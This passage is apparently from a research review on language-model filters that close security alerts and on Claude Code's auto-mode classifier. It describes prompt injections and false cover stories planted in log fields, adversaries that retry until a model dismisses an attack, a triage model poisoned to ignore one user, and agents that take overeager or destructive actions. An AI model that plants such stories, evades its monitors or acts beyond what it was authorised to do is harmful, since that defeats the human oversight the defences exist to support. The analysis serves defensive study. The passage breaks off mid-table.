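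Following its instructions, the classifier compares the action first with more than twenty blocking rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

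Requests that leave their scope open should therefore be especially hard, and an independent test suggests they are. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for work on servers and software deployments. Each made the user's aim clear but left the target, the possible damage or the level of risk unspecified. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have blocked.

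This figure combines two failures. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) bypassed it this way. The classifier judged the other 160, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. These percentages imply that, of 142 dangerous actions, the classifier blocked 27 and wrongly allowed 64, while the other 51 never reached it. Auto mode's miss rate was highest in clean-up tasks, at 92.9% of dangerous actions. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent tended to edit the system's record files directly.

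By the same arithmetic, the classifier blocked 27 of 91 dangerous actions (30%) and 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%), so on these requests a block was no sign of danger. This doesn't refute Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and attribute the difference to that choice. Their 70.3% also covers both stages of the classifier, so it doesn't give a separate value for k.

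The classifier can also lack information when the request is clear. A command may start a program already in the project, and the command's text doesn't show what that program does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which the tool the user asked for also destroyed a file. They used a different model, gpt-5.6-luna, as the classifier, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's own model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. When the same model instead received a report of what the command had done in a reversible trial run, harm fell to 6.9%.

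The report also reduced false alarms. Each dangerous task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and the share of twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Better evidence thus reduced both harm and false alarms, whereas a stricter filter normally catches more harm but raises more false alarms. On 682 more varied tasks, harm fell by less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. An agent with no approval step caused harm in 19.7% of those tasks, though it ran in a different program.

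More people now depend on the classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code has started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

### Attacks that an unrestricted model removes from the queue

For network security, Canale measured how often a model dismissed real attacks in the simulated company. In the basic version, the model reviewed every combined alert and could close any of them. Over a day and a half, the detector found 39 of the 73 attacks, and 59 of its alerts gave the model some evidence of an attack.

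| Dismissal stage | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without search tools, both models removed about 90% of the false positives, along with 31% to 44% of the attacks the detector had found. Each detected attack had only about one and a half alerts on average, so closing one alert often dismissed the whole attack.

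The models never cited an event that was missing from the alert. The smaller model gave identical verdicts when Canale ran it again on the same 169 alerts, so a second try would not have helped. Removing the tables that connect people, devices and services had a larger effect, cutting the share of all attacks still flagged after its review from 30% to 21% without reducing false positives. With search tools, Gemini 4 dismissed three fewer attacks, but its false positives nearly tripled.

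### When a search finds nothing

Searching the logs helps only if the model draws the right conclusion from the results. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of organising an investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The model could search the logs surrounding each alert before closing it or passing it to an analyst.

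The simplest method ran up to three searches and then decided. The second searched step by step, and the third took a majority vote of three such investigations. The fourth reviewed its own decision, and the fifth checked its decision by writing and answering questions. The simplest method did best overall but still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the fifth closed 70.2%.

Many of these errors followed searches that found nothing. The step-by-step method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the model often treated it as a reason to close the alert. Antipov described the same mistake when warning about missing logs.

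Across the five methods, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal, and 211 of them (18.4%) concerned attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed after an empty search was about as likely to be an attack as an alert picked at random. Alerts with few related records may be harder to judge for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that the empty searches caused the dismissals.

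Asking the model to reconsider made its decisions less accurate. After the checking questions, it corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong, and the number of attack alerts left open fell from 121 to 67. The model could still see its earlier reasoning when it reviewed each decision, and it usually reinterpreted the information it already had.

The five methods often dismissed different attack alerts. All five dismissed only 26 of the 225, so a team that closed an alert only when every method dismissed it would have kept 88% of the attack alerts open. It would also have kept 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts open and had to run five investigations per alert.

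### A remedy that requires evidence before closing

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that does not close an alert just because a search found nothing. One model gathers evidence and gives a verdict. A second model, which is given the evidence but not the first model's reasoning, challenges that verdict. A judge model then decides whether to close the alert, which it may do only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it.

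On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and left only 12 of the harmless ones open. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before passing one on, whereas the five earlier methods made roughly the same number in both cases. AIDA cost about 11 cents an alert, and the simplest method cost under two cents. At the worked example's 50,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost about $5,500 a day, far less than 500 analysts.

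The debate between models probably doesn't explain the drop in missed attacks. The judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them on false alarms that the first model would have escalated. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first model alone and the full system each missed four of 54 attack alerts. The drop seems to come from how the first model investigates, which includes recording an empty search as an open question.

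The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules, both triggered by noisy scans of a website, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. With hindsight, a filter that kept every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have closed fewer attack alerts and kept fewer harmless ones than AIDA did. AIDA closed four of the five attack alerts from other stages of the intrusion. It did better on a second recording with more varied attacks, where it closed one of 20 attack alerts.

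All 225 attack alerts in the main test came from a single intrusion. Even the worst of the five earlier methods left 67 of them open, so by Canale's measure none of the methods missed the intrusion. The 40.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an intrusion would be missed, especially one that raises only two or three alerts.

### Overrides in a fraud study

A model can also gather all the available evidence and weigh it badly. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), the language model Llama 3.3 70B investigated 60 simulated payments that a conventional classifier had already scored and found difficult to classify. Half were fraudulent. The language model overruled the classifier eight times, each time answering "not fraud" where the classifier leaned towards fraud. Six of those eight payments were fraudulent.

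In all eight cases, one reason the model gave was that the payment was closer to a known legitimate payment than to a known fraud. In one case, it called the classifier's score the strongest evidence, but its decision contradicted the score. It could have referred any payment to a person but never did.

At a working bank, most of the model's overrides would be right. Six of the eight were wrong here because fraud made up half of this sample, compared with only about 0.2% of all the payments that the classifier found difficult. The share of flagged frauds that the model cleared is a more useful figure, and based on Sharma's counts, it was between 20% and 40%. The classifier was right on 43 of the 60 payments, so it must have flagged 13 more frauds than legitimate payments. It flagged at least two legitimate payments, because the model correctly cleared two. It therefore flagged between 15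 and 30 frauds, of which the model cleared six.

### A better result from Amazon

Other tests found that far fewer real attacks were dismissed. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's own investigation agent on 794 cases in simulated cloud systems. They took 129 patterns from past incident records and replayed the attackers' actions, so that the agent had realistic logs to search. The agent dismissed 14 of the 475 real incidents (2.9%) and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the 319 false alarms, though their breakdown by incident type implies that it correctly dismissed slightly fewer false alarms, about 69%.

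Begimher and colleagues report that experienced analysts typically catch 85% to 90% of real incidents and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. By that standard, the agent misses fewer attacks than people do and clears about as many false alarms. But the analysts' figures come from operational data, where people work under time pressure, and the agent judged different cases. Amazon also tested its own agent, and chose false alarms for which an investigation would find clear evidence of harmless intent.

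Some of the worse results may be out of date because they come from GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which are old models by late 2026. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana et al., 2026) compared 11 models on longer security investigations. The newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, clearly outperformed the earlier models, but the best model fully solved only eight of 25 cases. Canale also found that Gemini 4, a current model, dismissed 31% of detected attacks, though at a low reasoning setting.

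### Why these rates cannot be ranked

| Filter | Real cases wrongly closed | Harmless cases closed | Share of test cases that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning heart-alarm programs, no extra data | 8% | 88% | about 30% |
| Auto mode's second stage, overeager actions | 11% | 95% | separate test sets |
| Auto mode's classifier, ambiguous requests | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 without limits | 36% | 90% | about half |
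| GPT-4.1, simplest method | 40% | over 99% | 18% |
| AIDA | 3% | 99% | 18% |
| Amazon's agent | 3% | 73% | 60% |

Only the rows for GPT-4.1 and AIDA come from the same alerts. The others differ even in what they count as a case, which is a heart alarm in one row, an agent's action in another and a security alert in a third. The figure for ambiguous requests includes misses by auto mode's first stage, which elsewhere counts as the detector. The organisers of each test also decided how hard it would be. The heart contest left out disputed alarms, for instance, while Ji and colleagues looked for ambiguous requests.

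Even when two filters are tested on identical cases, the one that loses fewer attacks but clears fewer false alarms may be better for a large team and worse for a small one. If their rates carried over to the worked example, Amazon's agent would leave about 92 true and 13,300 false alerts open each day, and Gemini 4 would leave about 61 true and 5,000 false. A team of 140 analysts could read either queue in full and would find 92 attacks with Amazon's agent and 61 with Gemini 4. The 27 analysts in the example could read only part of each queue, and if they chose alerts at random, they would find about 18 attacks with Amazon's agent and 31 with Gemini 4.

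A fair comparison would therefore hold the workload constant. Every filter would receive the same detector's alerts in their natural proportions, and testers would adjust each filter until it left the same number of alerts open per day. For each type of attack, they would then calculate the share of detected attacks that each filter dismissed. Canale's recall within ten false positives a day comes close to this measure, but it also counts attacks that the detector missed.

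Such a test needs many attacks. If a filter dismissed none of 150 detected attacks, testers could be 95% confident that it dismisses fewer than 2%. The supercomputing centre in Yang's data records about one incident a month, so collecting 150 there would take more than twelve years. Testers would have to replay old attacks or stage new ones, and the result would hold only for similar attacks.

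## Whether the author of the evidence can change the verdict

The closing rates so far are for attackers who ignored the filter. An attacker who expects a model to judge the alert can try to influence the model through the evidence, because the attacker usually wrote part of it.

The systems in Canale's simulated company record the time of each event, its source log and whether the action succeeded. But the person or program under suspicion chooses the program's file name, the command line, the title of a code change and the reason given for taking emergency access. Outsiders can also add text to the logs without an account or access to the logging system. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a server logs the web address a visitor requests and the username a visitor tries, so the attack request itself puts the attacker's text in the log.

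A dismissal stage can't ignore these fields, since a command line may be the only record of what somebody tried to do. Its task also makes it prone to accept excuses. In the model's instructions, Canale warns that legitimate activity often looks suspicious and lists examples such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage. In AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues let the judge model close an alert on positive evidence of a harmless cause, and a convincing lie could pass for such evidence.

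### Orders and cover stories

A prompt injection is an instruction to the model, for example to return a particular verdict, whereas a cover story is false data, such as a justification claiming that an engineer was repairing a fault.

The usual defence against injection is to instruct the model to treat every field as data and never as an instruction. A model can follow this rule perfectly and still accept a cover story, because following the rule means weighing the story as data.

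A written explanation is evidence of innocence only if harmless activity comes with one more often than attacks do. Let h be the share of harmless alerts that come with a plausible explanation, and a the share of real attacks that do. Then

odds of innocence after reading = odds before reading × (h / a)

Suppose the other evidence makes an alert equally likely to be harmless or an attack, and an explanation accompanies 60% of harmless alerts (h) and 5% of attacks (a). The explanation then multiplies the odds that the alert is harmless by 12, raising the chance from 50% to 92%. If attackers learn this and always supply an explanation, a becomes 100% and the true chance falls to 38%. A model that learned from ordinary alerts would still estimate 92% and might close the alert.

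Pandey and Bhujang tested how the type of text added to malicious log entries affected whether GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model, labelled them benign. The entries were artificial, and each condition included 120 malicious ones. Direct orders never worked. False claims that somebody in authority had approved the entry worked on 68% of the malicious entries. When the researchers labelled the fields as untrusted data, this fell to 15%, but text that imitated the system's own output worked on 17% with or without the labels.

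Other models may be less resistant to orders. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, also planted instructions in log fields, and Canale reports that they succeeded in up to 88% of attempts. Earlier results are a poor guide to whether a model will obey or resist. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple program, based on earlier research, to imitate a model's responses. It predicted that orders would succeed 92% of the time, but the success rate with the real model was 0%.

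Their results also matter when the model is allowed to summarise alerts but not close them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote summaries without any defence, text imitating the system's output made 96% of them omit the attack, play it down or conclude that no action was needed. None of those summaries contained an explicit "benign" label, so a check on labels would have missed the problem. An analyst who decides from such a summary is indirectly exposed to the attacker's text.

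### An adversary that tries again

Canale tested orders and cover stories separately. The first experiment added fixed, instruction-like text to fields an attacker can write, and compared each case with the same case without the text. When every such field in the attack's own events contained the text, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the smaller model, closed one case it had kept open without the text and kept open three it had closed. Gemini 4 made no such closures and became more likely to call the activity malicious. About 10% of verdicts changed for unrelated reasons, so the one closure is not evidence that the text helps an attacker.

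The second experiment used an automated adversary, itself running on flash-lite. It wrote text for the fields that a real attacker would control, received only the verdict, and tried again if the case stayed open. The successful texts were cover stories rather than instructions. The counts below were calculated from Canale's percentages.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
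| Already closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases, which the adversary attacked | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one try | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four tries | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight tries | 15 (56%) | not tested |
| Closed under a closing policy | 8 (30%), eight tries | 2 (8%), four tries |

The percentages leave out cases that the model would have closed anyway. With those cases included, the smaller model kept 59% of cases open without added text and 26% after eight tries, while Gemini 4 went from 86% to 71%. The smaller model's drop is nearly as severe as the one from 90% to 30% in the worked example, but Gemini 4's is much milder.

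However, Canale allowed only four tries per case against Gemini 4, and a budget cap ended that test after 28 cases. With four closures in 24 cases, the true rate could be from about 5% to 37%. Some of the four closures may also be due to chance, since Gemini 4's verdicts vary from run to run and Canale did not resubmit the 24 cases with neutral text to see how many would have closed anyway. But the adversary was a weaker model than its target, and a stronger one might have closed more cases.

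The eight-try figure better describes an attacker who rehearses in private on a copy of the same model than one who retries on a live network. On a real network, an attacker rarely learns whether the security team closed an alert. Failed attempts are also conspicuous, since the model called the activity malicious in more than 80% of all attempts, so an attacker who kept retrying would probably attract an analyst's attention before succeeding. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), which studies automated code review, points out that attackers can keep refining their text against publicly visible review settings, while the reviewer has one chance to notice.

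An attacker may be able to rehearse on a different model from the one they target. Canale tried the texts written against the two Gemini models on a small open model trained to sort alerts. That model closed five of 34 cases without added text, and 11 when the attacker could pick the best of the borrowed texts for each case.

Canale's recommended pipeline lost none of the seven attacks the adversary targeted. It did better because the adversary could influence so little of it. Only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model's verdict had an alert containing text the attacker had written. In two of the seven targeted attacks, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but each attack had another alert that the adversary couldn't influence. With no losses in seven attempts, the true loss rate could still be as high as a third.

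### Malware with a false account of itself

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a cover story on models that judge whether a program is malicious. They added false descriptive material that presented each malicious program as a legitimate security product, but left its behavior unchanged and the suspicious evidence visible. Each model judged each file once, so the attacker had no chance to adapt.

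The main test used 50 malicious Windows programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of them malicious in their original form, and the researchers used those 35 to compare three models.

| Verdict with the cover story added | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious or unknown | 1 | 25 | 15 |
| Malicious | 4 | 10 | 20 |

Explicit orders in the text changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 verdicts to benign. The story did mislead the model, which is good evidence that orders and stories need separate tests.

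The table probably overstates the story's effect on the other two models. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files by Gemini's original verdicts, so the other models may have rated some of them lower even without the story. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files "suspicious" both with and without the story, so up to nine of its 25 lower verdicts may not be due to the story. For Claude Opus 4.7, this applies to at most one file.

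An alert downgraded to "suspicious" stays open, but it may go unread if analysts sort their queue by severity and the malicious cases fill the day. A downgrade can also delay an automatic response. In Canale's simulation, a system that isolated machines on confident "malicious" verdicts contained attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. Even when the models kept a malicious verdict, confidence fell by about seven percentage points for GPT-5.5 Pro and two for Claude Opus 4.7, which could prevent an automatic response that requires a minimum confidence.

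The story was less effective on 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled software for hijacking household devices. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 16 of them benign. The other two models called none benign, and one rated only one program below malicious while the other rated only three that way. According to Choi and colleagues, the story worked better on the Windows programs because the claimed product better explained their behaviour.

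The test shows that a model's resistance to injected orders is a poor guide to its resistance to false explanations. It used only one kind of cover story and fewer than 100 files, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind current models, so the results don't show how often today's best models would accept such a story.

### Why reassurance gets less scrutiny

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that how much a model doubts an unsupported claim depends on whether the claim is reassuring. They asked models to look for security flaws in short pieces of real code, each of which had a flawed and a repaired version. They also gave the models notes from an analysis tool, some of which they had falsified. The falsified notes included false assurances that a missing safety check was present and false alarms that the check added in the repair was missing.

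False assurances lowered the flaw detection rate by 11 percentage points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. The tests covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 judgements, so the pattern is not limited to one model.

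If this carries over to security alerts, it is a problem for the dismissal stage, where most alerts are false alarms and a model has to decide when reassurance is good enough. The models in Liu and Gao's study could have refuted each false note by reading the code they were given. A model judging an alert often can't check what it is told unless it has access to the right records.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best wording raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of code but did not help on a fresh set. Choi and colleagues had more success when they told the model that the attacker controlled everything in a file and that it should verify any claim the file contained about itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro's benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 programs to 15, though an attacker would still get more than two fifths of the programs past the model.

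### Withholding the suspect's words

The most direct defence is to withhold the agent's explanation from the monitor that evaluates it. Anthropic's auto mode does this by hiding the agent's words and its tools' results from the classifier. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives that text, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this.

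Withholding this material did not reduce accuracy overall. The classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions when Anthropic let it read the agent's messages and the tool results. When the user's messages were also withheld, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. The remaining drawback is the loss of context described earlier.

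The agent still writes the commands that the classifier reads and can name the files it creates, so some of its own words remain. Security teams face a bigger problem because the suspect's words and the evidence are often in the same field. Code review has a similar problem, and an unrelated paper also called *ALIBI* (2026) tested false safety claims in code comments. It rejects deleting all comments because earlier research found that comments help models spot flaws. One of its alternatives is to get a separate verdict from the code alone, and another is to have a second model delete only the comments that the visible code can't confirm. Liu and Gao report that keeping unverifiable comments away from the code worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

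A security operations centre could adapt this by asking for a first verdict based only on what its own systems recorded. A second reading would include the suspect's text but could only make the verdict more serious. This would prevent a cover story from closing an alert, but every harmless alert that only the suspect's true explanation could clear would stay in the queue.

### Marking facts and claims

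A less drastic defence is to show the model everything but mark where it came from. Choi and colleagues propose that the software preparing the evidence should label each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. For example, any program can contain the name of a well-known company, but a valid digital signature normally requires that company's secret key. The software can check the signature and report the result, so the model doesn't have to infer whether the name is genuine. Choi and colleagues did not build or test such a system.

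Liu and Gao tested a version of the idea. They checked each of the tool's notes against the code in a separate model call, then showed the main model which notes had failed. On 300 fresh pairs of code samples, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. The method also needs extra model calls for every alert.

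Anthropic also now gives the classifier facts that don't depend on the agent's account. It tells the classifier whether the destination of an upload is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Not all these attacks involved misleading text, so the results are only indirect evidence about cover stories.

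A verified fact can still mislead if it is taken as proof of something it doesn't establish. The signature on the malicious 3CX app confirmed who had released it, but not that it was safe.

### Checking a claim against an independent record

The strongest version of this defence is to check the claim against a record that the suspect could not have written. Suppose an engineer's account takes emergency access to a photo service at 02:10. The engineer enters a ticket number in the form's reason field and writes that the service is running slowly. The alert has a risk of 0.8, so the model may close it under Canale's policy.

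A model that reads only the form finds a specific, ordinary explanation and might well answer "benign". With a lookup, the software first infers from the reason that the ticket should exist, concern the photo service, have been open at 02:10 and be assigned to this engineer. It then searches the ticket system.

If the ticket doesn't exist or concerns another service, the record contradicts the claim and the alert stays open. The false reason is also evidence against the engineer's account. If the ticket system is down, the claim is unverified and the alert stays open.

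The software should also check who opened a matching ticket. If the same account opened it at 02:08, the ticket isn't independent evidence, because whoever controls the account could have written both the ticket and the reason. A ticket that the monitoring system opened automatically at 01:55, when the service slowed down, is much better evidence. The software should then compare the ticket with what the account did. Restarting the photo service fits the ticket, but copying the customer database doesn't, so even a genuine ticket doesn't justify closing an alert about the copying.

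The lookup keeps *a* in the earlier formula low, because any attacker can write a plausible reason, but few can arrange for an independent system to have recorded a matching fault 15 minutes earlier. An intruder could still get a genuine ticket by causing the slowdown, and an insider could wait for one.

The main drawback is false alerts from people who keep poor records. In the worked example, the dismissal stage correctly closes about 47,500 false alerts a day. If a third of those closures depend on a written explanation, and a fifth of the explanations have no matching record because somebody fixed the fault first and filed the ticket later, about 3,200 more false alerts stay open each day. The queue would more than double, and the company would need about 60 analysts instead of 27. Better record-keeping would reduce that number, but engineers would have to change how they work.

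### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The best published result against hostile text comes from an evaluation of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which text from an outside source was meant to make a coding agent do serious harm, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

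This is good evidence that the complete product resisted those attacks, but weak evidence about the classifier. Even without auto mode or any other permission check, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, or about twice if the average covers 720 attempts on each of the three models. The agents refused nearly every attack themselves, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

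OpenAI's results in the same evaluation are more informative about what a reviewer can add. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, about 137 of 720 attacks succeeded (19.03%). With an automatic reviewer, about 42 did (5.83%). The reviewer therefore seems to have prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and not against any of the models tested. The evaluation used July 2026 versions of the products and a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Ten runs of one scenario are less informative than ten different scenarios. If the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample, the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios.

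The scenarios tested whether outside text could take control of the agent, not whether a false explanation could get the classifier to approve an action it had already flagged. Later in August 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful attack on auto mode outside that test set, though it was not a prompt injection in the usual sense.

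### A test that would settle the matter

A decisive test would start with real attacks that the detector had already flagged and let an adversary control only the fields a real attacker could write. The adversary should be at least as capable as the model it is trying to mislead. It should get a fixed number of private rehearsals and then one live attempt, since few attackers could retry unnoticed on a working network.

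Each attack would need a control in which the testers submit the same alerts equally often with neutral text. Without it, they couldn't separate the effect of the story from the model's inconsistency. The testers would count lost cases as well as closed alerts, because an attacker who can close one alert may be unable to reach the others. With 300 attacked cases instead of Canale's 24, a measured rate of 17% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

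The testers would then repeat the experiment with each defence. They would also run harmless alerts through the same system, since a filter could keep losses low by rejecting every innocent explanation. If checking claims against records kept losses close to the untargeted rate and left few enough alerts for analysts to review, the case for letting models close alerts automatically would be much stronger. If losses stayed well above that rate, a team would have reason to forbid automatic closure when the verdict depends on something the suspect wrote.

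## Whether the filter or the watched model can be the adversary

The attackers in those tests could only write text for the filter to read. A filter can also be biased towards closing alerts because of how someone trained it, what exceptions it has learned, or what its developers rewarded. If the monitored activity comes from an AI agent, the agent may also try to get its alerts closed. Researchers have directly tested badly trained filters, but the evidence about agents is less direct, and much of it concerns the pressures of training or teamwork rather than scheming.

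### A model trained to ignore one user

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested whether somebody could train a triage model to dismiss every alert about one person. In their scenario, a security team at a critical-infrastructure operator runs an open model on its own machines. The team finds and installs a tuned version that scores better on a security benchmark, unaware that its maker trained it to call alerts about a user named Alice harmless.

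The alerts in the experiment were artificial, each giving a user's name and one line about a suspicious process. The clean training data had 850 benign alerts and 150 malicious ones. Karlsen and Eilertsen corrupted it by adding 100 malicious alerts about a user named Alice, labeled "benign". They tuned two small open models and then tested them on other malicious alerts about Alice.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary test alerts | Malicious alerts about Alice called benign |
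|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean tuning | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, corrupted tuning | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, untuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, clean tuning | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B, corrupted tuning | 82.7% | 100% |

The corrupted models look like a huge improvement over the untuned ones, and a team that downloaded one would have no clean version to compare it with. Overall accuracy is also a poor way to find this kind of bias. If a company has 200 employees and attacks are spread evenly among them, a model that dismisses every real alert about one employee loses half a percentage point of recall. It loses even less accuracy, since most alerts are harmless.

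The corrupted models may, however, have simply labeled every alert benign. About 85% of the clean alerts were benign, so a model that did this would score about 85%. Both corrupted models scored 82.7%, slightly less than that. The untuned Qwen model scored 17.3%, and the two figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if it labeled every test alert malicious and the corrupted models labeled every one benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the corrupted models dismissed other users' malicious alerts. The blind spot may therefore not have been confined to Alice, and a model that dismissed everything would be much easier to catch.

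The experiment does show that corrupted examples can push a model towards dismissal, most clearly for Llama, whose dismissal rate for Alice rose from 20% to 100%. Whether they can do so for one user and leave the rest of the filter working is a separate question. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite earlier research suggesting that an attacker needs roughly the same number of corrupted examples regardless of model size, and that hidden behaviours can survive later safety training. They also warn that real logs are far more varied than their alerts.

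A team could test for a bias like this by resubmitting each malicious alert under different names and comparing the verdicts. But an attacker could tie the bias to a file name or a supplier instead, and testers can't vary every field. A closing policy is a more general safeguard because even a corrupted model can close only the alerts the policy allows.

### Exceptions that the system learns

An attacker doesn't need access to the training data if the system learns from its own alerts. When analysts find that an alert is harmless, they often suppress similar ones. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, described an attack they called target conditioning, in which an attacker could cause harmless alarms of one kind until the security team filtered them out, and then carry out a real attack that would have raised the same alarm.

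They tested whether an attacker could trigger false alarms, but not whether a security team would respond by suppressing them. A tool they wrote, and did not release, set off nearly all the rules in Snort, an intrusion detector, without any real attack. To make harmless imitations of attacks harder to produce, they proposed that detectors check the context of a suspicious message, such as whether the two computers had opened a connection.

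Teams keep exceptions despite this risk because exceptions remove so many false alarms. In Canale's simulation, one set of rules raised 4,310 false positives a day. A second version used a 12-hour warm-up to learn which rules fired on which people and devices during harmless activity, then suppressed alerts for those combinations. It raised 62 false positives a day, but recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60. If an intruder were already active during such a warm-up, the system might learn some of the intruder's activity as normal.

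A system can also develop a blind spot without anyone writing an exception. Canale's risk score gives less weight to rules that fire often, so when 300 new, harmless programs were installed each day, the rule that flags unfamiliar programs lost most of its weight. Recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 0.70 to 0.05. No attacker caused that drop, but one who could make the rule fire often enough would benefit in the same way. A separate classifier that judged each program by its contents, regardless of how many others arrived that day, found 95% of these attacks, with between one and six false positives a day.

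Users of Claude Code also create exceptions, some of them broad, such as letting it run any Python program without asking. Anthropic drops the broad exceptions when a user enters auto mode, because otherwise the classifier would never check the commands that could do the most damage. Narrow exceptions, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that its list of exceptions to drop will always be incomplete.

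### A reward that favours closing

A developer can also accidentally teach a filter to close too much. Canale tried a small model, Qwen3-4B, in place of Gemini 4. It first learned from labelled examples (supervised training). Canale then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The main part of the reward depended on the verdict.

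| Model's answer | Reward if the alert is an attack | Reward if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

The rest of the reward depended on which events the model cited as evidence. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the average reward for each verdict is

closing = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

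review = p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.5p

malicious = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) = 1.5p − 0.5

Closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it to review when 1 − 2p is greater than 0.5p, or when p is below 0.4. For example, if an alert has a 35% chance of being an attack, closing it scores 0.30 on average and sending it to review scores 0.175. Answering "malicious" scores highest when p is above 0.5. Review is therefore the best answer only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5, although a security team would want a person to look at almost any alert with a 35% chance of being real.

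A heavier penalty should help. If closing an attack costs L instead of 1, closing pays more than review only when

p < 1 / (1.5 + L)

With L at 5, the threshold falls to about 15%. L would have to be nearly 100 to stop the model from closing alerts with more than a 1% chance of being attacks.

Canale held the ten attack types out of training, then tested the model on 83 alerts from those types and on alerts from familiar types.

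| Training | Held-out-type attack alerts closed | Familiar-type attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of supervised training | 36% | 11% | 89% |
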